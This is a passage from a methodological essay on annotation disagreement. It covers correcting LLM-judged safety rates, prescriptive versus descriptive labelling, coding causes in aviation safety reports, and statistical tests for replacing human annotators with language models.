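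Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 responses from ten models in 12 South Asian languages, and reported that 18.7% were unsafe. Kappa was 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.67 between the annotators themselves. GPT-4o agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but this does not show how accurate the 18.7% is. If GPT-4o caught 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, the true rate would be about 21%. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones instead, the true rate would be about 12%.

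A rate can also stay almost the same while many labels change. In Ferrao and colleagues' relabelling, 15.2% of prompts went from safe to harmful and 12.3% went the other way, so the share of harmful prompts rose by only 2.9 percentage points. This small net change is reassuring for someone who needs only the overall rate, but not for someone who wants to train a filter on the individual labels.

Disputed labels cause a different problem, because the formula assumes that each answer has a correct label. Suppose that one chatbot gives clearly harmful answers to 4% of dangerous questions and changes the subject on another 10%, while a second gives harmful answers to 8% and changes the subject on 1%. The first chatbot is better if changing the subject counts as safe, with 4% unsafe answers against 8%, but the second is better if it counts as unsafe, with 9% against 14%. More annotators would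 not settle which chatbot is safer, but publishing the results under both rules would show readers that the ranking depends on how changing the subject is labeled.

Ordinary mistakes are easier to correct for. A developer can have people label a random sample, use it to estimate s and t, and then solve the formula for u. The estimates should be separate for each chatbot and language, since a judge may miss more in one language than in another. This requires many labels. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had people check 3,000 responses, which is only about 25 for each model in each language.

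## Disagreement as error or as information

Correcting an unsafe rate for a judge's mistakes makes sense only if every answer has a correct label. Researchers disagree about how often one exists. Many treat a disputed label as a defect in the data. Others treat it as information about the text, and some think the variety of human judgement is worth preserving for its own sake. None of these views quite fits accident causes, because the cause of an accident is a matter of fact that an annotator often cannot determine.

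### Three views of a disputed label

Most teams that code safety reports treat disagreement as error. They assume that if two analysts give a report different codes, at least one must be wrong, and the team should find out why. The usual remedies are clearer categories, more training and adjudication.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that every text has one correct interpretation. They asked people which relation a medical sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence described patients with severe kidney failure who showed signs of a fibrosis after receiving gadolinium agents. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". The scheme defines a cause as sufficient to produce the condition and a side effect as only a possible result of a drug, but most experts could not tell which one the sentence expressed.

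Disagreement can also show which texts are clear. Every annotator chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about another, in which people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus because antibiotics were in short supply. The second sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but does not state it. A developer who keeps the individual labels can see that the first sentence is the better training example.

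According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), datasets usually lose this information because projects use too few annotators or merge their labels by majority vote. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call the result a "consensus trap". Plank prefers the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" implies that two labels cannot both be right. The term covers ambiguous texts, uncertain annotators and questions with several good answers, but not slips of attention, which Plank counts as errors.

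Aroyo and Welty go further and write that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative". This is too strong for safety reports, because an undamaged aircraft is still undamaged even if every analyst records damage. Their evidence is about what a sentence expresses, while a safety analyst wants to know what happened on a flight.

Whether a label counts as a mistake depends on whether annotators are meant to record what the text says or what they know to be true. In a study by Aroyo and Welty, medical experts marked haemophilia as the cause of a joint disease in a sentence that only credited a physician with identifying the relationship. The experts knew that the causal claim was true, but Aroyo and Welty count the label as a mistake because the sentence does not express that claim. A safety organisation may want its analysts to use such background knowledge, although it can also lead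 them to code the usual cause of an event instead of the cause on the reported flight.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. They write about preference data, which records people's choices between a chatbot's answers and which developers use to train the chatbot. They cite evidence that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were due to error.

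This argument applies only partly to accidents. Whether tiredness made a crew miss a checklist item does not depend on what people value, unlike whether a friendly answer is better than a short one. But a causal code can also assign responsibility to the crew or to the managers who wrote their schedule, which is some reason to record the views of both pilots and managers.

For cases that need a single decision, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. An accident board could likewise choose its codes by majority vote and record the dissents. Naval Safety Command's advice to deselect contentious codes instead removes the disagreement from the record.

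### Labelling by rule and labelling by judgement

Part of this dispute disappears once a project decides what its labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, the project writes one standard, and annotators apply it even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own judgement, and the dataset works like a survey. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a project does not choose between the two, its labels will serve neither purpose.

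To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

These figures imply that annotators called about 20% of the posts hateful when they used their own judgement and about 17% when they followed the detailed rules. The rules therefore hardly changed how many posts annotators flagged, but with the rules they mostly flagged the same ones. The short definition did not have this effect, so a one-line description of a code may not be enough to produce agreement.

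The experiment is good evidence that rules can remove disagreement, but it does not show that the labels improved. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a UCLA project that classified violence on television. The researchers aimed for high agreement and achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

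### Which approach suits accident causes

Kraus and Kroll sort labelling tasks by how much they depend on the annotator. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. When people say what a picture shows, guidelines help, but some pictures are ambiguous. Identifying sexist language depends on the annotator's experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement in the last two cases.

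Accident causes fit this scale badly. A rule can specify that a factor counts only if the event would probably not have happened without it, but an analyst cannot use that rule to determine whether a rested crew would have armed the speedbrakes. That is a question of fact rather than of the analyst's values, and the available evidence is not enough to answer it, so an expert's answer is more like a forecast than an opinion.

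An agency could therefore use rules for definitions and thresholds, and treat any remaining split as a sign of uncertainty. If ten analysts apply the same threshold and three code fatigue, the report probably leaves it unclear whether fatigue contributed. The split does not mean that fatigue was 30% of the cause, or that there is a 30% chance it contributed, because the analysts may share a bias.

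Rules can also make annotators agree on the wrong label. The simplest way to get agreement on fatigue is to code it only when the reporter states that tiredness contributed. The captain in the runway report writes only that both pilots were tired, so nobody would code fatigue. Agreement would be nearly perfect, but the database would miss fatigue whenever a crew did not connect their tiredness to the event. Aroyo and Welty found a similar rule in the guidelines for an older dataset, which told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. A sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come "here" to escape the chaos of the capital therefore counted as locating her in the capital.

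### The need for comparable counts

The best argument for a single standard is that agencies want to compare counts from year to year, and personal judgement makes the counts depend on who does the coding. Suppose one analyst codes fatigue in 30% of reports, another codes it in 10%, and they share the work equally. The database then shows fatigue in 20% of reports. If the first analyst handles three-quarters of the reports the following year, the figure rises to 25% even though crews are no more tired than before.

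A shared rule prevents this, even if it isn't very good. If the rule misses half of fatigue cases every year, a real doubling in cases will still appear as a doubling.

This is a strong reason to keep rules stable, but not to delete individual codes. An agency could have several analysts code a random sample of reports each year and calculate the average share who record fatigue. That share is comparable over time if the agency draws the analysts from similar staff. The agency could also mix a fixed batch of old reports into each year's work. If analysts now find more fatigue in the same reports, their standard has changed. (Aroyo and Welty list the belief that labels stay valid for ever among seven "myths" of annotation.)

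Some disagreement consists of plain mistakes, which is another good reason not to keep all of it. Kraus and Kroll make this point against researchers who would treat every response to a subjective task as equally valid. If an analyst accidentally ticks Distraction instead of Fatigue, storing that label as a minority view would make the data worse.

### Telling mistakes from variation

Xu and colleagues define an error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction. By this definition, the label alone cannot show whether it is an error, and two analysts can agree even when one of them has made an error. For example, an analyst who codes the runway report as fatigue after misreading "eleven hours" as the length of a single flight has made an error, even though the code matches analyst C's.

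Asking annotators for their reasons exposes such cases. Having them judge each other's reasons, as in the VariErr project, adds a check by people who did not choose the label. Colleagues who trained together may accept the same bad reason, so at least one judge should come from outside the group. Letting annotators mark the items they were unsure about takes less work. Plank reports that such marks were valuable for evaluating models on another dataset.

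With many annotators, patterns of agreement can also help identify unreliable ones. Aroyo and Welty first remove the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalised for a difficult batch. They then compare each worker's answers with the combined answers of everyone else, and with those of every other worker individually. They consider a worker unreliable only if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any individual. This method protects a minority whose members think alike, but it does not protect a lone flight surgeon on a panel of pilots, who might be the only one to recognise the effects of fatigue.

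Having annotators label the same items twice shows whether their disagreements persist. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), five procurement experts read sentences from sales documents and sorted them by the kind of value they offered a buyer (performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no value). Each expert labelled 62 sentences twice, and the two labels matched for about 71% to 90% of the sentences, depending on the expert. Fleiss' kappa between the experts was only about 0.28.

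These figures are not directly comparable because kappa, unlike the percentages, excludes chance agreement. But a kappa of 0.28 can be converted into percent agreement for any assumed mix of labels. If the experts used all four categories equally often, they agreed 46% of the time. If half of their labels were "no value" and the rest were evenly divided, they agreed 52% of the time. Agreement between experts would reach 71%, the lowest figure for one expert's consistency, only if about three-quarters of all labels were in one category. So the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences between experts as well as experts changing their minds.

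The analysts changed their labels mostly on sentences that fitted several categories, and much less on sentences that clearly offered no value. A changed label is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. An analyst who has misunderstood a definition will probably repeat the mistake, so a consistent label can also be wrong.

### Finding the problem in the scheme

Rair and colleagues also tested whether the scheme itself caused disagreement. They broke the three categories of value into nine yes-or-no questions and had five language models answer each question for 4,699 sentences.

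Some questions were unclear. Among sentences that at least one model labelled a "mandatory requirement", the models split three to two in 38% of cases, compared with 23% for "perceived quality". Other disagreements arose because a sentence fitted more than one category, as did 45% of the sentences in which at least one model identified some value. The figure was still 36% when Rair and colleagues counted an answer only if three models gave it. If an advertisement describes software as intuitive and ten times faster, annotators can agree on both points and still choose different categories.

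The experts, like the models, had trouble separating performance from user experience. They were divided between these two categories on 37.5% of the sentences with some value, and between the other pairs of categories on only 16.5% and 14.9%.

The same approach would help with the runway report. An agency could ask separately whether the crew had missed a checklist item, whether they were tired, and whether the tiredness contributed. A, B and C would then disagree only about the last question.

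### Comparing a classifier with the spread of labels

If a project keeps the individual labels, a developer can test whether a classifier predicts how annotators divide. Suppose again that 70% of analysts code the runway report as a skill-based error and 30% as fatigue. One measure is the squared difference between the classifier's probability for a code and the share of annotators who chose it. Averaged over all reports, this is a version of the Brier score. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

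JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

Here p is the share of annotators who chose a category, q is the classifier's probability for it, and m is the average of the two. The sums run over all categories. Both measures are 0 when p equals q for every category.

| Classifier's probability of skill-based error | Scored against the majority label | Squared difference | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
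|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 0.0625 | 0.085 |
| 0.65 | Correct | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 0.0625 | 0.047 |

The classifier in the last row is wrong when judged by the majority label. But it has the same squared difference as the overconfident classifier in the first row, and a lower divergence.

This kind of test needs many annotators, because a small group's split is a poor estimate of how a larger group would divide. On reports like this one, a classifier that always predicted 0.70 would still have an average squared difference of 0.07 from the split among three analysts, and 0.014 from the split among 15. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels in their medical task settled at about 15 workers per sentence. Trained analysts might need fewer, but three may not be enough.

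A classifier also scores higher on these measures when it predicts annotators' mistakes, so a project should first remove known mistakes from the labels. Even then, a good score is not evidence about what caused the event.

### Separate scores for agreed and disputed labels

Scoring agreed and disputed labels separately keeps good results on easy questions from hiding poor results on difficult ones. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested this on 300 posts about a German state election, all removed by TikTok. People answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.667 for whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), so the researchers scored models against the majority answer. For the other three, alpha was between 0.38 and 0.55, and they compared the models with the spread of human answers.

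The table compares the medium-sized and largest models from two families. A higher F1 is better, and so is a lower Brier score.

| Question and measure | Gemma, medium | Gemma, largest | Qwen, medium | Qwen, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (F1) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| About Saxony (F1) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Intolerant (Brier) | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Meant to entertain (Brier) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
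| Thought-provoking (Brier) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to do best on agreed questions but often do worse than medium-sized models on disputed ones. Their figures only partly support this. The two Gemma models scored about the same on the agreed questions, and the largest Qwen model beat the medium one on two of the three disputed questions. Intolerance was the only disputed question on which the medium-sized model did better in both families.

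The researchers estimated each model's probabilities from five runs, so a model that gave the same answer every time looked certain. The larger models may have scored badly on intolerance because their answers varied too little between runs. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026.

Sorting whole questions into agreed and disputed suits safety databases, because an organisation needs only a double-coded sample to calculate alpha for each field. "Aircraft Damaged" would probably count as agreed and fatigue as disputed. Sorting individual reports this way is riskier, because three analysts often agree on a report that would divide a larger group.

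### The alternative annotator test

An organisation that wants to replace some of its annotators with a model needs a yes-or-no decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each annotator in turn and using the remaining annotators as the standard. The test has five steps:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
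2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each item, how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
3. The researcher calculates how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A t-test checks whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε, which allows for the model's lower cost. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
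5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In an invented example, three analysts, A, B and C, and a model each decide whether fatigue contributed to each of 100 reported events. The analysts are unanimous on 75 reports, and the model's answer differs from theirs on 15 of these. On the other 25, one analyst disagrees with the other two. The model's answer matches the majority's on 20 of these 25 reports. The dissenting analyst is A in 13 of those 20, B in five and C in two.

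When the researcher leaves out A, the model does better on the 13 reports where it agreed with B and C against A. A does better on the 15 where the model disagreed with all three annotators, and the other 72 are ties. The model is therefore at least as good as A on 85 reports, and A is at least as good as the model on 87.

| Analyst left out | Model at least as good | Analyst at least as good | p-value with ε = 0.2 | Result after correction |
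|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 87% | 0.0005 | Model wins |
| B | 85% | 95% | 0.012 | Model wins |
| C | 85% | 98% | 0.039 | Model does not win |

The model wins against two of the three analysts and passes, even though each analyst agreed with the others more often than the model did. With a margin of zero, it would have won against none of them. Choosing the margin ε means deciding how much agreement to give up to save experts' time. A margin of 0.2 seems too generous for codes used to decide which incidents to investigate.

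The basic test also works badly for rare codes. Suppose all three analysts assign a code to the same five reports out of 100. A program that never assigns the code does as well as they do on the other 95, so it scores only five percentage points below each analyst and passes easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which most safety codes would need.

They also prove that the ideal model for this test always predicts the majority vote. A model that noticed causes most analysts overlook would therefore do worse than one that copied the majority. Results can differ between parts of one task. On pictures of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape, so an organisation should test each safety code separately.

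### Testing without a fixed panel

Few organisations can have the same three people code every report in a test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 − α) may rise by at most 10%. If the analysts' alpha is 0.60, it must be at least 0.56 after the replacement. The model passes only if at least 95% of the samples stay within the limit.

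Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, the program that never assigns the rare code would now fail. Replacing one analyst's label with "no" in every report would lower alpha from 1 to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues had one dataset of photographs with known correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. With the standard prompt, models passed 71 of 201 comparisons across 20 datasets, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

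About 100 items are often enough for the test, but the researchers recommend it only when alpha between people is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. The contributing-factor labels in the SmolLM2 study, with a kappa of 0.059, would not qualify.

A model can also pass by following the larger of two groups of annotators. If most analysts think like A, a model that codes reports as A does could pass even if it never codes fatigue where C would. Omar and colleagues suggest two variants for projects that want to represent both groups. One tests the model separately against each group, which requires three labels per report from each. The other also fails a model whose labels are much more uniform than people's.

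### What these methods cost

In Jung and colleagues' study, pharmacy students took about ten minutes to judge a drug reaction. If analysts take as long to judge a safety report, the costs differ greatly.

| Method | Labels needed | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating reports | A second label on 60 reports from the same person | 10 hours per analyst |
| Separate scores for each field | Two labels on each of 100 reports | 33 hours |
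| Alternative annotator test, either version | Three labels on each of 100 reports | 50 hours |
| Comparison with the spread of labels | 15 labels on each of 300 reports | 750 hours |

A small safety office could find 50 hours but probably not 750. Reasons and peer judgements take extra time for every report, so it makes sense to collect them only where analysts have already disagreed. Rare codes make all of this work take longer, because a project has to add reports likely to have the code and adjust the overall results to account for them.

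A new panel coding old ASRS reports would have only the published narratives, so its disagreement may be greater than the doubt that remained when the first analyst coded each report.

Existing databases rarely help, because few keep separate codes from several annotators. Plank urges projects to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for a small part of the data. This could take very little extra work in safety projects. Wiegmann and colleagues, for example, already had independent codes from at least two flight instructors for every accident before discussion settled their differences.
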